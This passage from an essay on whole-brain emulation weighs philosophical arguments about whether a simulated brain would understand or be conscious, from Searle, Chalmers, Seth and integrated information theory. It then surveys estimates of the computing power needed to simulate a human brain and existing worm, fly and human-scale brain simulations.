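Searle also considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is the kind of program the emulation argument relies on. He replaces the computer with a man and an enormous set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows the program to open and close the valves. Once he has turned the right ones, the answer in Chinese comes out of the pipes. Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power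 to produce understanding.

This example relies on the reader's intuition that pipes understand nothing. But a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and a man turning one valve a second would need about three million years to turn one for each synapse. Nobody can picture such a system well enough for their intuition about it to be strong evidence. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that it seems just as strange for 10^11 neurons to produce conscious experience, and yet they do. Searle could answer that people know from their own case what neurons can do, but don't know this about pipes. That is true, but it only justifies being unsure whether the pipes understand, and Searle is certain that they don't.

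Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. He considers it an open empirical question whether some other chemistry could do the same. He also grants the emulation's abilities, because his thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### Storms and calculators

Searle's shorter argument, which people repeat more often, is that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down a neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone.

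However, a simulation of some activities does perform them. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* accepts the point about storms but asks whether a simulated calculator adds and multiplies. It does, and anyone can use the results. Someone who emulates an old Atari console can likewise play its games. Whether a simulation performs an activity depends on what the activity consists of. Rain is falling water, so simulating it on a computer doesn't produce any. Adding is getting from some numbers to their sum, so anything that does that reliably is adding.

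Much of what people call thinking resembles adding, in that simulating it produces a real result. A simulated accountant could fill in a real tax return, and a simulated mathematician's proof would still be a proof. A simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, is therefore a bad comparison for the abilities that make up sapience.

The analogy with simulated storms and digestion might still be a good one for consciousness, and for understanding in Searle's sense. Searle accepts that his desk adding machine can calculate, but says that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that the symbol means four. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation of something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation isn't sufficient for digestion, but people disagree about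 whether it is sufficient for consciousness, and each side can find an example that suits it. Some reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it, but Seth points out that this assumes simulated people can feel.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers tries to get past this stand-off. He defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern in which the state of each part depends on the earlier states of the other parts and on inputs from outside. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. He argues by assuming the opposite and following the consequences. ("Qualia", in the title of his paper, are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

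1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same organisation but no experiences at all. Chalmers calls this copy Robot.
2. Now replace one of the original person's neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Replace a neighbouring neuron too, and connect the two chips directly. Carry on until only chips are left. The person's behaviour never changes, because every chip does what its neuron would have done.
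3. The person was conscious at the start, and the result at the end is just like Robot. Somewhere in between, experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded away.
4. If it vanished suddenly, then swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it faded, there is a halfway case, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but all he experiences is a tepid pink. He is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
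6. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe, so he rejects the assumption that Robot has no experiences.

In a 1992 book, Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position would know what was happening. As the chips spread, he would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for this thought to occur, because the remaining neurons and the chips are all doing just what they would have done anyway. This reply is correct unless beliefs can change without any change in the brain's processing.

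The fading argument does not rule out a silicon copy that is conscious but sees blue where the person sees red. To argue against this, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. He imagines stopping just before that stage, installing the next batch of chips beside the tissue they would replace, and adding a switch that puts either the chips or the tissue in control. Flicking the switch back and forth would make the person's experience alternate between two colours while he was looking straight at an apple. The person would notice nothing, since his organisation is the same either way. Chalmers considers this even less believable than Joe's case.

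The arguments so far are about a brain made of chips, but an emulation is a program that may run on a single computer. To cover that case, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written records of the neurons they look after, until one person does it all. The result is very close to Searle's room. Chalmers argues that if the organisation survives every step, so does the experience, though the experience doesn't belong to the person keeping the records.

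Chalmers admits that his argument has a few loopholes, one of which concerns speed. A circuit from a much slower system would not work inside a normal brain, so he cannot use the switch to compare the two directly. A critic could therefore claim that slowing a mind down changes its experiences. Chalmers thinks this would be an arbitrary way for nature to work, but the loophole would apply to a slow emulation.

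### Where a critic can resist

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the replacement argument begs the question. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, it will change as the material changes. Seth, who reports the objection, adds that experience can change without the person noticing.

Chalmers replies that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention judge their own experiences fairly well. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but he says that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But all the familiar cases involve ordinary brains, and Joe's is half silicon. Joe's sincere reports are no evidence for either view, because the set-up guarantees that he will make the same reports whether or not his experience fades. The same problem applies to the switch. Chalmers predicts that anyone who tried it would report an unchanging red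 and become more convinced that organisation is what matters, but a critic would predict the same report.

The argument now rests on the claim that a conscious being's judgements about its own experience cannot be as wrong as Joe's would be. This is plausible, and Chalmers claims no more than that. Someone who already has strong reasons to think that what a brain is made of matters can reject it without contradiction.

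Other critics doubt that a chip could ever replace a neuron. Seth cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what neurons do depends too closely on their chemistry. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which ties their signalling to their metabolism.

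Chalmers can accept all this. If no chip can match a neuron, then no silicon copy has the brain's organisation, and his principle doesn't apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the necessary organisation. But in such a world, the principle wouldn't support the idea of silicon minds.

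A simulation can treat nitric oxide as one more quantity to calculate. The objection, like Landgrebe and Smith's, is then about how much detail an emulation needs. If that detail is unattainable, the emulation won't behave like a person, and the question of whether it has experiences won't arise.

### Theories on which the hardware matters

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more direct reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on its hardware, specifically on how much its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. In a brain, billions of neurons act on one another through physical connections and feedback loops. In an ordinary computer, one simulated neuron affects another only because a processor fetches numbers from memory, changes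 them and writes them back. The same circuits do this whether the program simulates a brain or the weather.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, describes how Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to stored-program computers in 2024. They argued that such a computer could simulate another system with complete functional equivalence and still not share its experiences. The theory doesn't require living tissue, though. A machine could in principle be conscious if its physical components were connected the way neurons are.

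A supporter of integrated information theory could thus accept every step from neurons to chips and disagree with Chalmers only when the tiny people start taking over each other's work. Replacing each neuron with a chip keeps the brain's physical network, but replacing them all with one clerk and a stack of records, or one processor with a large memory, does not. This position implies that an emulation could complain of pain exactly as its original would, for reasons that matched the original's step by step, while feeling nothing. Whether that implication is a good enough reason to reject the position depends on how strong the independent evidence for the theory is.

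Seth himself favours biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that a brain lacks a computer's clean division between software and hardware, because its electrical activity, wiring, chemistry and cell upkeep continually alter one another. He also draws on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between "immortal" computation, which can run on any suitable machine, and "mortal" computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware that performs it. Ordinary software is immortal, but the machine running it uses energy to constantly correct errors and keep its ones and zeros distinct. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they work this way. If they compute at all, he thinks their computations are probably mortal.

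One of his examples comes from engineering. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting chips depended on where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others on room temperature. A standard circuit diagram would have left out these factors, but somebody who included them in a model could presumably still simulate what the chips did. The example shows that function can depend on material and that this makes simulation harder, but not that simulation would fail.

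Seth presents these as arguments about plausibility and doesn't claim to have disproved that silicon could support a mind. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course and becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. A faithful emulation is hard to judge by this standard, because its program would be very like a brain but its material would not be like one at all. Kleiner argues separately, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, someone could agree with Seth about which properties matter and still expect to find them in a machine that isn't alive.

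### The dispute in 2026 over simulation

Kanai and Ma take on Searle's storm directly. Whether a machine counts as a simulation, they point out, depends on how an observer interprets it, and a fact about observers cannot show that the machine lacks experiences. They distinguish three ways in which a machine can be related to a computation:

- *External simulation*: someone interprets the machine's states as standing for those of a brain or a storm.
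- *Implementation*: the machine's physical states change as the computation requires, for every relevant input and not just in one recorded run.
- *Intrinsic realisation*: in addition, those states are real divisions in the machine, which make a difference to what it does when something disturbs it.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then anything that intrinsically realises the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. A critic who denies that a simulation is conscious must therefore name the structure it lacks.

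In an emulation, one location in the computer's memory holds the voltage of a simulated neuron. If an engineer changes that number, the simulated neurons connected to that neuron fire differently, and the simulated person may say something else. This physical effect inside the machine would occur however anyone interpreted the numbers. But it passes through a shared processor, the feature that disqualifies the machine under integrated information theory. Kanai and Ma leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which organisation counts, so their result alone cannot decide this case.

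Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend the opposite view. They draw on a recent argument by Alexander Lerchner that people who believe programs could be conscious commit an "abstraction fallacy", mistaking a description of a physical process for the process itself. They argue that somebody has to decide which voltages count as a one, where the system begins and ends, and what its states stand for, because the physical facts don't settle these choices. Searle made a similar objection in 1980, remarking that one could describe a stomach as processing information. They hold that consciousness depends instead on the physical dynamics of systems that organise themselves and are grounded in metabolism, so two systems could perform the same computation but differ in the dynamics that consciousness requires. Bishop and Nasuto allow that people might build a conscious artefact,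 but not just by programming a computer.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Kanai and Ma make a conditional claim and Bishop and Nasuto deny the condition. I think the appeal to observers is the weaker half of Bishop and Nasuto's case. An observer decides to call a certain voltage "one" but doesn't decide what happens when an engineer changes that voltage, and Kanai and Ma rely on the effects of such changes. In reply to a related view, Bishop and Nasuto say that attention to mechanisms limits the choice of descriptions without eliminating it. That may be true, but the effects of an intervention are the same under every description that remains.

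The claim about metabolism is harder to assess. Every being that people confidently regard as conscious has a metabolism, but it also has neurons, a body and an evolutionary history, so we cannot tell from these examples alone which of these features is essential.

### What the objections mean for the emulation argument

Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, or the organism in its environment. A faithful emulation on an ordinary computer would match a brain in behaviour and computation, but might not match it in the other respects. So people who agree on everything the emulation does can still disagree about whether it feels anything.

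Most of the critics here could accept that some program has the general abilities of an adult human, as long as nobody concluded that it had an inner life. Searle grants, for the sake of argument, that the program gives the right answers, and Findlay and colleagues assume complete functional equivalence. Bishop and Nasuto object to inferring experience from computation, which the emulation argument doesn't do.

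The disagreement matters more for the question of how little computing a *conscious* program needs. If Chalmers is right, a brain emulation gives an upper bound for that too. If integrated information theory is right, a conventional computer could not run a conscious program at any speed, because consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected.

Seth comes closest to doubting that a simulated brain would have the abilities of a real one. He accepts that intelligence is largely about doing, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as the real thing. But he is unconvinced by the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, and he mentions the biologist Michael Levin's suggestion that living material gives access to distinctive kinds of competence. Some forms of intelligence might then be impossible to simulate adequately. If general human reasoning were one of them, the third line of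 the emulation argument, that the simulation would do what the brain does, would be false. Seth raises this only as a possibility and doesn't identify a human ability that no program could reproduce. Godfrey-Smith and Cao's doubts about replacing neurons also concern behaviour, so experiments could help to settle them in a way that they can't with Joe.

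## How much computing would simulating a brain take?

A simulation that tracks only which neurons are firing needs much less computing than one that also follows nitric oxide as it spreads through the tissue. Nobody knows how much of this detail a brain's abilities depend on, so there is no single figure for the computing required. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of a human brain running at normal speed, and 10^30 FLOP/s for one that tracks where protein complexes sit inside each cell.

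### The cost of each level of detail

A model can leave out small-scale detail if the large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and fades without following each atom, but they can't predict a turbulent fluid without simulating its smallest movements. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and the whole organ. If it doesn't, emulation is infeasible. Stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, which is some reason for caution about this assumption.

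The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. Levels 1 and 2 describe a brain as a set of modules or connected regions, and level 11 includes quantum interactions. Sandberg and Bostrom give no FLOP/s figure for these three, but the table shows their estimates for the rest. A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal to others, and an ion channel is a pore that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane.

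| Level | What the model tracks | Computing (FLOP/s) | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
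| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Each computing figure is the number of items in the model multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 3, 10^13 connections, each needing one operation per update and 100 updates a second, require 10^15 FLOP/s. At level 4, 10^15 connections, each needing ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, should require 10^19, although the roadmap prints 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates "quite debatable" and claim only that the order of magnitude is right.

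Most of the experts invited to a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, a ten-million-fold range of computing in the table. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Early emulations could well need more detail than later ones, because researchers would not yet know what they could leave out. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the roadmap, draws the level at random around level 5, detailed electrophysiology.

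Even within one level, the computing required depends on the modeller's choices. For level 5, the roadmap divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, or about 12,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may often be enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its body. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron as a single point or as five compartments takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed the same, the total would be roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The roadmap's computing estimate for level 5 is at least 30,000 times higher, and much of the difference comes from the number of compartments.

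An emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a full body would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and that simulating surroundings that convince all the senses would take several times that. They call the surroundings a minuscule fraction of the total, which is true from level 4 onwards, but at level 3 the surroundings could take nearly as much computing as the brain.

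### Counting spikes

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, whether or not the program copies the brain's workings. The evidence he takes most seriously comes from what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. In its simplest form, the calculation is

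synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike.

When a spike reaches a synapse, a program has to work out its effect on the receiving neuron. In the simplest model, the program adds the synapse's strength to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, according to recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. At one spike a second, 10^14 synapses would require 10^14 FLOP/s. At the same rate, 10^15 synapses and 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves room for effects such as a synapse weakening with repeated use, would require 10^17 FLOP/s. If the average neuron fires once every ten seconds, the lower figure drops to 10^13. Carlsmith finds mechanistic estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

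The roadmap's figure for spiking networks is higher largely because it is based on updating every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. A program that did the same ten operations at a synapse only when a spike arrived there, about once a second, would need 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^19.

Simulating the neurons themselves also takes computing power. In a common and very simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming current builds up charge, some of which leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when the charge reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, can take more than 1,000 FLOP per millisecond per neuron. For the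 whole brain that is about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

Suppose instead that no such formula is good enough, and that imitating one neuron takes a deep network, an artificial neural network with many layers. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that this network has a million connections, each needing a multiplication and an addition, and that it runs once every millisecond. Simulating one neuron then takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and simulating the brain takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how complex a single neuron is.

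The larger figure would be right only if the brain's abilities depended on everything the deep network imitates and no model that needs less computing could capture it. A network trained to match every fluctuation in a neuron's voltage may be reproducing a lot that makes no difference to thought. Carlsmith thinks that, within the mechanistic method, the case for lower numbers is stronger than the case for higher ones.

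### Other ways to estimate the brain's computing

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. If a program needing 10^13 FLOP/s did everything that one per cent of the brain does, then 10^15 FLOP/s would be a reasonable guess for the whole brain. But it is hard to know whether the program does everything. Image-recognition programs do part of what the visual cortex does, but neuroscientists are unsure what else it does. The retina's job is clearer, but the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Carlsmith therefore gives these estimates less weight. He treats those based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low. He gives even less weight to some recent deep-network models of retinal neurons, which yield higher estimates.

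The limit method starts from the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to reproduce the work behind each erased bit, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

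That assumption is the weak point, since the principle is about erasing bits and doesn't specify how much arithmetic would reproduce the result. Carlsmith says the method is not airtight but still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because his other methods give much lower figures.

The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain as evidence of how much computing the brain does. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* covers Carlsmith's conversations about such estimates with Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Carlsmith did not check the estimates and mentions the method mainly in the hope that others will develop it.

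He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under ten per cent. These are personal degrees of confidence, and he gives several reasons to be cautious about them. His training is in philosophy, neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and the thirty or so experts he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. None of the methods directly estimates the minimum computing power needed.

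If Carlsmith is about right, hardware fast enough to simulate a brain was already affordable when he wrote in 2020. A single graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. But a fast enough computer can still have too little memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses.

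### A worm and a fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and a home computer has ample power to simulate it, but nobody has yet reproduced everything a worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts, including OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the simulated neurons drive the body without receiving any sensory signals from it.

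BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, does send information both ways. Its builders modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connected them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail with the zigzag motion of a real one, and the correlations between its neurons are close to those recorded in living worms. However, the builders had electrical recordings from only five kinds of cell to check their model neurons against, and had to infer the properties of the others. BAAIWorm so far reproduces only this one kind of movement, while real worms also sleep and learn to avoid smells that they associate with harm.

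The worm's wiring diagram was less informative than people had hoped. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Many of these are neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

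A more impressive simulation is based on the complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues used the diagram to simulate more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They tuned only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. To choose it, they activated the neurons that taste sugar and adjusted it until a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

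With that one number fixed, the model made predictions about how flies feed and groom their antennae, such as which neurons would respond to a taste and which ones a fly needs for a particular movement. The team compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. This is good evidence that wiring and very simple neurons account for a lot of what these circuits do, and that some simulations can leave out most of the chemistry.

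It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the fly's life. The simulated neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model has no body, leaves out the direct electrical connections between cells, and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. The team also did not test courtship, fighting or a fly's memory of being rejected by a mate.

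Matching an animal's behaviour doesn't require a model of its brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed simulation of a fly's body and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it. The simulated fly walks and flies along the paths of real flies, including their sudden turns. It reproduces more of a fly's visible behaviour than Shiu's model does, but it gives no evidence about what a fly's neurons are doing.

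### Networks as large as a human brain

When Zanichelli and colleagues completed their survey in September 2025, researchers had detailed models of only particular regions or circuits of mammalian brains. The largest of these that the survey describes is of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The Blue Brain Project built it without a wiring diagram. Its program placed the cells at realistic densities, joined them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number matched measurements. Critics such as Yves Frégnac object that this method produces wiring that is only statistically realistic.

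A model can also match an animal in one measurement and fail in another. In 2020 the Allen Institute simulated a piece of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The simulated neurons fired at realistic rates and preferred particular directions of movement, as real ones do. But in a later study, the model's pattern of electrical currents across the tissue didn't match recordings until the researchers changed some connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

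Human-scale simulations are much larger but much less detailed. Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate a human cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. Their network had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They checked its firing rates at rest and tested a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The network's output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range seen in animals.

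The cerebellum simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, and a shortage of arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason. At 40 FLOP each per millisecond, 68 billion simple neurons need about 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the K computer could do 11.3 × 10^15. The model's neurons were somewhat more elaborate than that, which explains part of the gap. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of the connections between processors. A processor may spend much of its time waiting for data on which distant neurons have fired.

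The largest run they describe, the Digital Twin Brain, had the full 86 billion neurons of a human brain but only 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer than half the lowest estimate for a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran it on 14,012 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time depending on how often the neurons fired.

The model's wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. Each cube holds nearly two million neurons on average, so the scans can show that two places are connected but not which neurons connect them. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those in scans of people looking at pictures. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. They also trained the model to predict how people would rate emotional images, and its predictions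 correlated at 0.655 with the actual ratings.

These results concern average activity and a single rating task, and they don't test whether the network can reason, learn or hold a conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards. A "functional brain emulation" has to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation has to produce the full range of the species' behaviour and learning, and the emulation argument depends on this second standard. Having the right number of neurons doesn't guarantee either, because a network of 86 billion randomly connected neurons could run at full speed without ever having a thought.

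### What nobody has measured

Nobody has mapped the synapses in a whole human brain. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex finely enough to map them. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Zanichelli and colleagues report that checking took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, one expert working full time would need about 150 million years to check the brain's 86 billion neurons. Images of the whole brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

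A recent AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. Even if it did as well on a whole human brain, checking would still take almost two million years of work, though the method may keep improving.

A complete map would still leave out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in a membrane. The receptors and channels determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. The map is also of a dead brain at one moment, so it doesn't show how the synapses would have changed as the person learned.

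Researchers could try to fill these gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. But a single high-density probe in a human brain picks up about 100 neurons at once, typically for ten to twenty minutes during surgery. Recordings alone also don't identify the right model, because many combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity. To choose between them, scientists switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. In animals they do this by adding genes that make neurons respond to light, but for ethical and technical reasons they can't currently do that in a living person's brain.

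A larger computer can search through more of these combinations, but finding the one that is true of the brain requires measurements that distinguish them. The shortage of data is already obvious in the worm, whose simulation takes little computing. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for roughly 20 seconds. They estimated, from the rate at which extra data improved the predictions, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

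Zanichelli and colleagues propose to measure everything in small animals first, learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and apply those rules to mammals. It is uncertain how well the rules would carry over. Few of the worm's neurons are thought to produce spikes, for instance, while human neurons rely on them.

Emulating a typical human brain, rather than a particular person's, might need much less data. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally. If human brains tolerate similar variation, a simulation could use wiring that is only statistically correct, as long as its cells and synapses followed the right rules. The human-scale networks already have roughly this kind of wiring, but they don't test the idea fairly because they have far fewer synapses than a brain and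 very simple neurons.

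## Why does the cost of simulating a brain set no minimum?

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of the brain to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. The brain and its thoughts are the same in every estimate, but the more detailed models include more of the brain's physical activity. If the coarse model worked, the extra computation in the larger estimates would go into simulating details that don't matter. Even the coarse model might do a lot of computation that thinking doesn't require.

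### A calculator inside a laptop

An online essay about AI hardware illustrates this with two ways to multiply a pair of numbers on a laptop. You can tell the processor to multiply them, or write a program that simulates a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and let the simulated calculator do it. Both give the same answer.

Some round, invented numbers show the difference in cost. Suppose the calculator has 10^4 transistors and takes 10^3 clock steps to multiply, and the laptop spends one operation on each transistor at each step. The simulation then takes

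10^4 × 10^3 = 10^7 operations,

while multiplying directly takes one. Someone who knew only about the simulation could correctly conclude that ten million operations are enough. If they concluded that multiplication *requires* ten million, they would be wrong by a factor of ten million. A more realistic simulation would mislead them further. If the program spent 10,000 operations on each transistor's voltages at every step, the total would rise to 10^11, for the same multiplication.

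The waste comes from simulating the calculator's transistors and from copying its method of multiplication. Suppose the calculator multiplies digit by digit, and a program using the same method without simulating any transistors takes 100 operations. Leaving out the transistors then reduces the number of operations from 10^7 to 100, and switching to a method that suits the laptop reduces it from 100 to one.

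The same division applies to brains. As before, let R be the computing an emulation uses and M the least that any sapient program could use. Let A be the least needed to run the brain's own method of thinking, however the program does it. An emulation is one way of running that method, so

M ≤ A ≤ R, and R/M = (R/A) × (A/M).

R/A measures the waste from simulating the brain's hardware, and A/M measures the waste in the brain's method. Both ratios are at least one, but nobody knows their values. Sorting shows why the second ratio matters. A program that copied only the method of a chip running bubble sort could still need about 500,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000.

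Like the simulated calculator, an emulated person would use far more operations than arithmetic requires. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, points out that a computer can add up or sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. An emulated person running at normal speed would also need an hour. Even if the emulation needed only 10^15 FLOP/s, it would use about 4 × 10^18 operations for a sum that takes 999 additions. Brains are unusually bad at sums, though, and the gap is probably much smaller for seeing or walking.

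The calculator example is also easy because everyone knows what a calculator is for. Someone who found the chip and didn't know what it did might have to simulate it before they could replace it. Nobody can yet describe what a brain computes in the way that "multiplication" describes what the chip does. Seth doubts that a brain's method can be separated from its material, and if he is right, A may be close to R. But if a program that needs less computation exists, the amount it needs doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it.

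### Physical detail that carries no signal

Engineers use models with dozens of adjustable parameters to capture everything measurable about a transistor, but to work out what a digital chip computes, they can usually treat each transistor as an on-off switch. Similarly, a neuron's chemistry is extremely complicated, but its role in a computation could be as simple as firing when two inputs arrive together and a third doesn't.

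Sandberg notes that a neuron model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, compared with about 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Using it would reduce the computation needed to simulate the brain's neurons from about 10^17 FLOP/s to 10^15. Izhikevich's model would be enough only if thinking depends on the behaviour that both models reproduce.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a general reason to expect savings of this kind in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a blog post from 2011. Brains process signals, so they must maintain a reliable relation between certain inputs and outputs. Any physical system that does this has far more degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its state can vary) than it has signals. If all the extra variation affected the outputs, the system would process signals badly. So evolution, like an engineer, has had to isolate the signals from most of the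 physics around them. Weather doesn't process signals, so Hanson thinks forecasting it is a poor comparison for emulating a brain.

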